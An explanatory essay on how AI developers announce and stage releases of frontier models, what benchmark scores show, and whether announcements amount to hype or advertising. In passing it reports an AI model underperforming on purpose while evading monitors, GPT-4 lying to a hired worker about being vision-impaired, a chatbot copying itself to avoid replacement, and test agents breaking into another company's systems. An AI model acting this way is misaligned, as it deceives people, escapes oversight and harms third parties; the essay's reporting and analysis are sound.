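# How AI companies' announcements and staged releases affect hype and research norms

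## How AI models and results reach the public

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies decide when to announce a new model, what to say it can do, and who may use or inspect it. They now announce some models before anyone outside the company can try them, and release others to a few chosen organisations before everyone else. Some observers consider this responsible, while others consider it advertising. Some also complain that it damages the way researchers credit and check each other's work, even when every claim is true. To judge these views, readers need to know how a model gets from the laboratory to its users and how researchers ordinarily come to accept a scientific result.

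### From internal model to general availability

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, went through most of the usual release steps. A developer's own staff use a new model first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation of Astra (a test of whether the model does what people intend) that could block internal use. Anthropic held a similar 24-hour review for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), employees then had access to an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the company published the card.

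Outsiders can inspect nothing at this stage unless the developer invites them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that the White House had settled a voluntary framework for such tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the text. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

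A company may publicly discuss a model that only its staff can use. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), explained that it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards, and promised details at launch. During those weeks, readers had to rely on OpenAI's statements because they could not try the model themselves.

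The launch came two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered a briefing for reporters. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, included praise from early-access customers, score tables with columns for rival models, and prices. OpenAI also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can be long (the one for Anthropic's Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages), and they include much that a sales brochure would leave out. But the developer both writes and corrects the card. A day after publishing the Mythos card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and revised its account of an outside group's findings.

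At this point outsiders can read everything that has been published but can rerun few of the tests. *Path to Astra* reported that an older OpenAI model went after forbidden targets 56% of the time in one in-house safety test. The launch post gave 48% for what looks like the same test, and readers have no copy of the test to help them find out why the figures differ. They may not have access to the model on launch day either. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, relayed an outside firm's ranking of Astra and added that he would write more once he had access.

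OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and over the following days to paying ChatGPT customers and to developers who call the model from their own software. A week after launch, OpenAI told businesses in a post that Astra was available in its work and coding products. The most advanced hacking uses remained limited to a small group of testers.

In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, deciding before each step whether to proceed. Some developers release successively larger versions of a model, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Others release a model to particular groups of users. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The terms allowed only cybersecurity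 work. Anthropic noted in the system card that its formal safety policy had not required the restriction.

Companies can also stage a release by permitted use. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the existing partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The model had also drawn attention while access was restricted. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release, recalls "months of headlines that teased" it.

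Companies also stage releases for reasons other than caution. Anthropic, for example, said it phased Fable 5 into its subscription plans because it could not predict demand.

Once a model is a paid service, anyone with an account can test it and publish the results. Customers see the model's outputs, but its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data stay on the company's servers. Anthropic's card describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-generated material. The product may also differ slightly from what the company tested. OpenAI warns that its scores come from a research environment or its developer interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. Companies can also suspend access, as Anthropic did with both June models before later restoring it.

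When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model, keep a copy and inspect it much more closely than a closed one. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published. Open-weight releases are also the most common by simple count. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued 139 releases by eleven developers in 2025 and classed 94 as open-weight, 35 as closed and 10 as fully open source. However, the count gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models, and the models at the centre of the disputes over restricted access are closed.

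### How a scientific result becomes accepted

Research reaches the public by an older route, which Shevlane describes for AI in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Researchers change something about how they train a model, measure the effect on standard tasks, and write a short paper. They often post it at once as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. They also submit it to a conference, where other specialists judge its merit. If the reviewers accept it, the researchers present it in a talk or at a poster, and they are expected to put their code and often the model online so that others can check that it performs as described. In mathematics, the paper usually goes to a journal and the checking can take far longer, but the order is similar.

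A result becomes established partly through acceptance by a conference or journal, and partly as other people repeat it, use it and fail to find faults in it. Shevlane points out that nobody owns an idea in a published paper, and that its authors can demand only a citation from those who build on it. Citations and publications count towards jobs and promotion, so researchers care a lot about who gets named. Research norms are the shared expectations about credit, disclosure, checking and publication. They have little legal backing and depend on people following them.

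A company blog post can contain the same findings as a paper, but the developer chooses the tests, the comparisons and the date, and no reviewer can delay publication until the developer adds a missing experiment or cites earlier work. Some posts meet scholarly expectations anyway. In footnotes to the Astra launch post, which mainly introduced a product, OpenAI presented two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. It chose to link the proofs and to credit Julia Stadlmann with the previous record for one of them.

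Companies can publish results faster in a blog post than in a conference paper. Baack and colleagues estimate that major AI conferences take five or six months from submission deadline to publication. By then, a developer may have replaced the model the paper describes. Baack and colleagues also argue that company posts now largely define the state of the art, for researchers as well as for the public.

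### What a benchmark score and a formal proof establish

Most capability claims (developers' public statements of what a model can do) rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A score shows how well a model did on those tasks under particular conditions, and changing the conditions can change the score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Both figures are correct, but the standard harness treats every company's model alike, while the other is closer to how customers use Astra. OpenAI had already found that the same two settings raised an earlier model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public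 version of the games.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In a test of reverse-engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Contamination can also raise scores, because the model may have seen the answers during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a new version that OpenAI built to address possible contamination, using flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination alone, but it shows that a score of 100% means little without a description of the test.

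Comparing companies is even harder. Baack and colleagues found that only one developer used 63.2% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements. They did not count system cards, so the figure covers only the benchmarks companies choose to advertise, and companies may report more.

A formal proof is a different kind of evidence, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem holds as stated, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English sentence in the announcement. The check also doesn't show whether the result is new, whose ideas went into it, or whether anybody understands why it is true, which are the questions in dispute over the AI-written mathematics of 2026.

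### Who an announcement is for

A single launch post has to serve readers who want different things. Users want to know what the model will do for them and how much it costs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that a more intelligent model is no longer enough for them, and that a release now also needs new tools and answers to customers' worries. Investors want signs of future revenue and of a lead over competitors. Governments want early warning of dangerous abilities and a chance to test for them. Researchers look for the method, the test settings, the failures and some form of access.

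Rival companies read the score tables and have their own launches to time. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates in the week of Astra's release. Developers also have a reason to disclose less, since a full account of how they built a model would help rivals catch up.

Journalists need news and someone to quote. Baack and colleagues cite one analysis that found industry sources led AI coverage and journalists often took their claims at face value. They also cite a study of newspapers in three countries, which found that reporting did not necessarily fuel hype. A journalist with a deadline and no access to the model cannot easily check a score. News stories can also easily omit the test conditions, which a researcher would look for first, when these appear only in a footnote.

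### What counts as hype

People use the word "hype" loosely. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a definition of it as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), the philosopher Kristen Intemann argues that hype exaggerates what is good about a piece of science in a way that defeats the purpose of communicating about it in that setting. On her account, calling something hype involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide what the communication was for.

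A more testable definition of hype is publicity that raises expectations beyond what the available evidence supports. To apply it, one estimates what a claim would lead its audience to expect and compares that with the evidence public at the time. The estimate requires some judgement, but surveys and experiments can inform it.

Under this definition, it matters how a claim goes wrong. If a developer reports a score that its model never achieved, the claim is false, and anyone with access to the model and the test can show that. A developer can also mislead with true statements, for example by accurately announcing that its model has solved ten open problems but leaving out how many it tried. Solving ten out of twelve and ten out of five thousand are both remarkable, but they should lead a reader to expect very different things of the next attempt. If the developer instead publishes the number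 of attempts and the proofs, and then holds a press conference, it is publicizing a true claim. People may object on other grounds, such as haste or credit, but this isn't hype because the expectations match the evidence.

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Astra leads most of the comparisons in the launch post, but in the same tables three of Anthropic's models score higher on a general intelligence index run by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. The best of them scored 65.7, against Astra's 61.2. OpenAI disclosed these scores, but the slogan may still mislead people who don't read as far as the tables.

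Some claims can hardly be checked. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the Astra briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra meets this definition. Without an agreed definition, no test result could prove either side wrong. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change in a future so distant and undefined that hardly anyone can verify them now, and argues that this uncertainty helps sustain investment. It seems fair to call such a promise hype when the speaker presents it as settled, and an ordinary forecast when the speaker says how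 uncertain it is.

Intemann's definition of hype concerns exaggerated benefits, but people can also expect more danger than the evidence supports. When a developer warns that a model is too good at hacking for general release, it is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. Such warnings need to be checked against the evidence, just as claims about benefits do.

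## The case for early announcement and staged release

Supporters of how developers now release their strongest models make two separate arguments. The first is that people should get access to a powerful model gradually, because some mistakes cannot be undone. The second is that the public should hear about such a model before being able to use it. Each argument needs its own defence, because a company could accept the first and reject the second by restricting a model without announcing it.

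### Why release a model in steps

A developer cannot withdraw published weights, so a mistake with an open release is permanent. Anyone who downloads a copy can also remove the safeguards. Shevlane notes that AI researchers, unlike most scientists, build the things they study. He says the models they share have a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because other researchers judge them as scientific results rather than as hazardous machines. Any regulation comes after the copies have spread.

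The point is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch it off. But switching it off doesn't undo a break-in already carried out with its help, and competitors may have already trained their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic built one of Fable 5's classifiers to catch distillation, partly because the copies could lack safeguards.

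Developers also can't list in advance everything people will do with a model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's response, "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and using what happens with each to prepare for the next. Each release is supposed to produce evidence that could change the next one. In August 2019, for instance, OpenAI said it might change its plans for the largest version of GPT-2 based on findings from four outside research groups or misuse of the version it had just released.

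OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a better example. Staff trying out a model trained for very long tasks ran into new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. If it had launched the model publicly right after the original tests, its customers would have found the failures instead.

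The last step in the argument is that delay gives defenders time to prepare. In software security, they need that time because they have more to do than attackers. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a mathematical game. Each round represents a week, in which both sides attempt one step, and the AI model they use determines their chance of success. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were hardly better off. Withholding a new model from everyone did not give defenders an advantage either. They gained most when they had the new model and attackers were still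 using the old one.

For Mythos Preview, the game's best policy was about 168 days of exclusive access for defenders, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The exact figure deserves little weight because the chances of success were estimated by one language model simulating five experts. The best window also shrinks to 84 days if the two sides compete over one flaw instead of two, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay from the range in which a limited window is the best choice. The preference for giving defenders access first is more robust. It held in 80% to 95% of runs when the researchers varied the simulated experts' estimates.

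Several policy researchers had reached a similar conclusion without a formal model. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that trying to permanently keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it would be ineffective and oppressive. Although matching the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls very quickly. Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, or to improve screening of DNA orders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that society needs to adapt.

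Staged release should still give some defenders access to a model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that if developers deny a hacking tool to defenders as well as attackers, organisations become more vulnerable to attackers who obtain something similar elsewhere. It proposes that developers promote wide access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a few vetted defenders.

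### What the developers have committed to

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous ability and calls for stronger safeguards at each. When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it explained that a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI says it might release the model only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

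When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. In June it judged that it had them. Anthropic reported that outside hackers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and had found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic still released Fable 5, reasoning that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks but could make them slow and costly enough to catch.

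Landolt and colleagues point out that these policies cover whether a company may release a model, but not how long defenders should have it first.

OpenAI has also changed its account of why it proceeds gradually. It says it held back GPT-2 because it expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, but that it now expects steady progress, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, he describes that strategy as the industry standard.

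The argument for iterative deployment can justify releasing a model sooner as well as later. If every release teaches the developer something and helps the public adjust, a company with a finished model has a reason to release it. Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide, for each model, whether the lessons from the next stage of release are worth the risks.

### Why announce a model that people cannot use yet

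OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that gradual change gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening". They can only use that time if they know that something is happening, so a company that restricts a model in secret gives up much of the benefit of restricting it. Toner describes a buffer period that begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. A company can lengthen this period by holding a model back, which delays the end, and by warning people early, which moves up the start.

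Security staff have the clearest use for such warnings. *Behold Mythos!* reported in June that they had been preparing for a wave of AI-assisted attacks since Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman on how abruptly AI-written bug reports had gone from worthless to real: "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Willison thinks the caution was justified because people with no stake in Anthropic's sales were describing the same change, though he grants that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz.

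Warnings can also correct the public's picture of AI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "most of the world still thinks about AI as chatbots and better search" and calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". OpenAI sells AI and has an obvious interest in saying this, but some outsiders also want the public to be told more. The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, has called for a public registry of systems that cross important thresholds, listing the tests behind each classification, the tools each system can use and the safeguards it needs. The institute credits OpenAI with disclosing "unusually well", including facts unfavourable to the company.

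On Astra's launch day, for example, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. When testers told Astra to evade detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. This finding doesn't help sell the model, and outsiders would have struggled to discover it.

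Secrecy looks worst when a model can do harm before its release. People outside a developer can hardly take precautions against a model, or ask their government to, if they don't know it exists. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after the break-in and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and told the public four days later.

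Early warnings have to go out before the evidence is complete. OpenAI issued its August warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, and gave no test results. Supporters accept this because a company that waits until it is certain leaves others less time to prepare. The company can publish more detail later, while the model is still restricted, as Anthropic did with the Mythos Preview system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the card as Anthropic's first for a model not on general sale.

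### What has to be true for this to work

A staged release should respond to a real danger, or researchers and honest users lose access without any safety benefit. Unnecessary caution can still be partly defended as practice for when the stakes are high. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalls in a retrospective that people in AI policy largely welcomed the delay of GPT-2, even though the model was "not especially risky", because they wanted researchers to start developing norms for publishing work that others could misuse. But a developer can't use this defence many times before people stop believing its warnings.

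The delay also helps only until others catch up. Six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Shevlane concludes that staged release depends on coordination, because one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. Landolt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming in their game that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer chooses to let them catch up.

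*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. In its analysis, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders both try to build, buy or steal a substitute while an AI model is restricted. Restriction gives attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes at a faster rate. In the baseline, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so after a year of restriction an attacker would have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender 50%. Commey chose these rates for illustration, but a state intelligence agency would plausibly get a substitute before a hospital does.

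Giving selected defenders the model first can help, provided they finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. On Commey's assumptions, the chance that the defenders get there first is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

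With his rate for attackers and a six-month window, defenders who need an average of six months succeed about 52% of the time, and those who need three months succeed 74% of the time. Keeping the window open indefinitely would raise the slower defenders' chance only to 68%, because attackers would often find another route first. Under these assumptions, helping defenders move faster does more good than extending the window.

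The case for restriction is stronger when the main concern is less skilled attackers. They can rarely build or steal a substitute, so public release would give them almost all of the new ability at once. Whether a restriction is worthwhile therefore depends a lot on which attackers one fears most.

Finally, the warning has to be accurate. Exaggeration leads defenders to spend money on the wrong threat, and understatement leads them to prepare too little. Even an accurate warning may help attackers. In Commey's model, attackers search harder for a substitute the more they value the ability, so a vivid description of what an AI system can do might shorten the delay that defenders are counting on.

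### Can a company judge its own case?

A developer decides which abilities count as dangerous, runs most of the tests, picks the partners who get early access and then profits from the model. Defenders of current practice reply that the criteria are public. OpenAI published its framework well before its models approached the levels it now worries about, which makes it harder to accuse the company of inventing the Critical level to hype Astra. However, OpenAI can revise the framework and has said it will. A published threshold also leaves a lot to interpretation, such as how many systems count as "many".

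A second reply is that outsiders take part. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, and Anthropic says it is expanding access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. The UK institute's partial success against Fable 5 shows that outside testers can produce unwelcome findings and that the company may publish them. But Anthropic still decided what to do about the finding. Independent evaluators based inside the companies could see more, though their value as a check depends on what they are allowed to inspect and publish.

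The Dukakis Institute has a simpler objection. OpenAI sets the "Critical" threshold, defines the scale, and does the assessing. Outsiders can't tell how its rating compares with another company's. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would take the decision away from developers and have regulators run the levels of access. The companies have conceded some of this in principle. Altman writes that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI alone, and that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". But OpenAI and Anthropic still decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough for a release.

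## The case that announcements are advertising

A company that judges for itself when a model is ready also decides how to describe it, and critics expect it to describe the model as any seller would. They see the launch as an advertisement and think the warning that comes with it may be one too. Their argument holds even if some of the claims are true, provided that companies say what helps them sell and the public mistakes it for neutral information.

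### Money and timing

The argument starts with how much money is involved. OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO within days*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of sales. The company therefore needs customers and investors to expect much more growth, and each launch is a chance to persuade them.

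Raconteur, a business magazine, argues that the AI boom needs "narrative camouflage" because AI companies charge users far less than the computing costs. That is harder to say of Anthropic, which had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's figures. But such a company can still gain from high expectations. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public. Three weeks later it priced them at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

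Critics also look at the timing of announcements. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The same day, the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to go public, possibly in the autumn. Ars Technica's *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* pointed out the coincidence.

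The coincidence is weak evidence of planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) relied on one unnamed person, and Isaac and Metz's *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public* relied on two. OpenAI told Bloomberg only that it regularly evaluates "a range of strategic options". Unless the company was behind the leaks, it didn't choose the day the offering became news. Showing that OpenAI timed the result for investors would require dated drafts, internal messages, or a series of scientific announcements that fell near financial events more often than chance would explain. One pair of events can't establish such a pattern, especially at a company that makes announcements so often.

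The incentive was still real. OpenAI had confidentially filed its IPO paperwork by 8 June, as Wheatley reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). It then ruled out listing that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

### From launch post to headline

Critics go on to argue that the seller chooses the tests, that journalists and public figures repeat the results, and that corrections arrive after the public has stopped paying attention. All three happened with one story about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

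OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on two American television programmes and in the New York Times as a sign that AI could already manipulate people.

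Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) went back to the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the outside group that ran the test. Its researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and a false name. When the model lost track of the job, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could. The system card mentioned none of this. GPT-4 did come up with the lie about eyesight itself, but the researchers gave it the idea of hiring a human, while listeners would naturally conclude from Harari's version that the model had thought of that too.

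Quanta Magazine published its account about three years after the card. Four days later it corrected the essay, which had misdescribed how the researchers guided the model.

News of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, spread much faster. The columnist Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to write about the model in the New York Times. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport objected that the newspaper had subjected millions of readers to an alarming column, and pointed to Anthropic's long press release explaining its decision. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a digest of Anthropic's documents, stated as fact that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth.

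Some readers took the restriction as proof of the model's power. *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, Forrest's column for lawyers, treats the existence of a model too powerful for the public as reason enough to stop talking about "AI hype". This is circular, because Anthropic decided to withhold the model and ran most of the tests behind that decision.

### Researchers' own part

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that AI researchers produce much of the hype themselves, because they design the systems, choose how to measure them and describe the results first. Marketing departments and reporters therefore don't deserve all the blame. She defines hype as any claim about performance or ability that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support, such as saying that a model understands language when it has only scored well on a multiple-choice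 test. This definition is broad enough to include a careless sentence in a paper that nobody reads, although such a sentence raises no one's expectations.

Thais traces the problem to common habits in the field. Researchers test systems in tidy conditions and then release them into messier ones. They treat a narrow benchmark as a measure of a general skill, and they often leave out the uncertainty that a physicist would report with any measurement. They also use dramatic language. She cites a 2017 DeepMind paper that called a game-playing program "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had built it. Both phrases are defensible in a technical sense, because the program beat the best players and learned without records of human games, but a newspaper reader would probably take them to mean something grander.

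Funding reinforces these habits. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 figure, and Thais notes that many leading academics receive support from technology companies. Funders expect quick returns, so researchers gain by exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is and by playing down doubts about its safety. Thais calls this a "novelty trap", a term she takes from the social scientist Steve Rayner.

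### How a warning can sell

The novelty trap explains why a company would boast about its product, but not why it would advertise the product's dangers. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She recalls that Sam Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, and argues that AI executives have since moved on to warning about lost jobs. An employer who hears that AI will replace office workers may decide to buy AI products.

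Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made part of this argument in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its technology but calls the technology terrible instead of wonderful. For instance, someone who warns that an app controls its users' minds is repeating what the app's maker tells advertisers. The Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe.

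Vinsel was writing about critics, and some writers still apply the argument to them. The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* faults the US senator Bernie Sanders for his association with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that advanced AI will kill everyone. Sanders does not sell AI, and the article accepts that he means to help workers. Other writers now apply the argument to the companies. The book *The AI Con* describes fears of machines that outdo people at everything as symptoms of corporate hype that companies use to justify data theft and worse jobs.

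A warning might also help a company with regulators. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that talk of extinction drew politicians away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about existential risk, and a few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pressed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his argument but doesn't prove it. The Act that passed in 2024 also put new duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so if the warnings were a plan to avoid regulation, the plan had limited success.

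The charge that announcements are advertising comes from people who agree on little else. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* says that many of the industry's fiercest critics would side with David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, in calling Anthropic's warnings self-serving. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a "serious employment crisis" just as his company unveiled Mythos Preview, and Altman called the warning "fear-based marketing". Within four months, OpenAI issued its own warning about Astra. Altman competes with Anthropic, so his accusation deserves the same suspicion as the warnings.

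It is harder to show that fear sells than these critics suggest. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Anthropic's valuation leapt after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that anyone could buy access two months later. But Anthropic's sales were also rising very quickly in 2026, which would have raised its valuation even if it had given no warning about the model. The company has had a public share price only since November, so before then nobody could watch how the market reacted on the day of an alarming announcement.

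Anthropic's prospectus counts against the idea that investors like danger. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot" and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Lawyers shape such documents, and investors had already seen months of headlines about Mythos, but if Anthropic thought that fear attracted shareholders, the prospectus was an obvious place to stress the danger. Kayser-Bril himself notes that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks.

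Warnings about AI may also reduce public goodwill towards the industry. Axios reported that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that opponents and other obstacles had blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion in 2025. In a reply that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's hostility and blamed decades of distrust in companies and governments. If he is right, warnings do a company little harm, which makes them weaker evidence that it is sincere.

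### Deception, selection or belief

Critics who call an announcement advertising may mean that the company is lying, that it is leaving out inconvenient facts, or that it believes a claim it also profits from, and each accusation needs different evidence.

A company deceives deliberately when it states what it knows to be false or raises an alarm it doesn't believe. This has happened in AI. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to get better numbers for its marketing. To prove deception, a critic needs evidence of faked results or private messages that contradict the public ones. Kayser-Bril describes the classic case, a meeting in December 1953 at which American cigarette executives agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He has no such record for AI companies' warnings, and thinks it more likely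 that executives simply noticed how well the story worked.

Outsiders can more easily prove that an announcement is selective when they can compare it with the full record. Critics could check the GPT-4 card, for example, only because an outside group had run the test. A single omission may be due to carelessness or lack of space. The charge of selective reporting becomes convincing if a company's omissions repeatedly make its product look more impressive. Disclosures such as OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor are evidence against that charge.

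People can leave test conditions out of a good story even when they have nothing to sell. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google two years earlier and wasn't launching a product, told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server. He didn't mention that researchers had ordered the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost", an instruction Quanta Magazine found in the corresponding transcripts.

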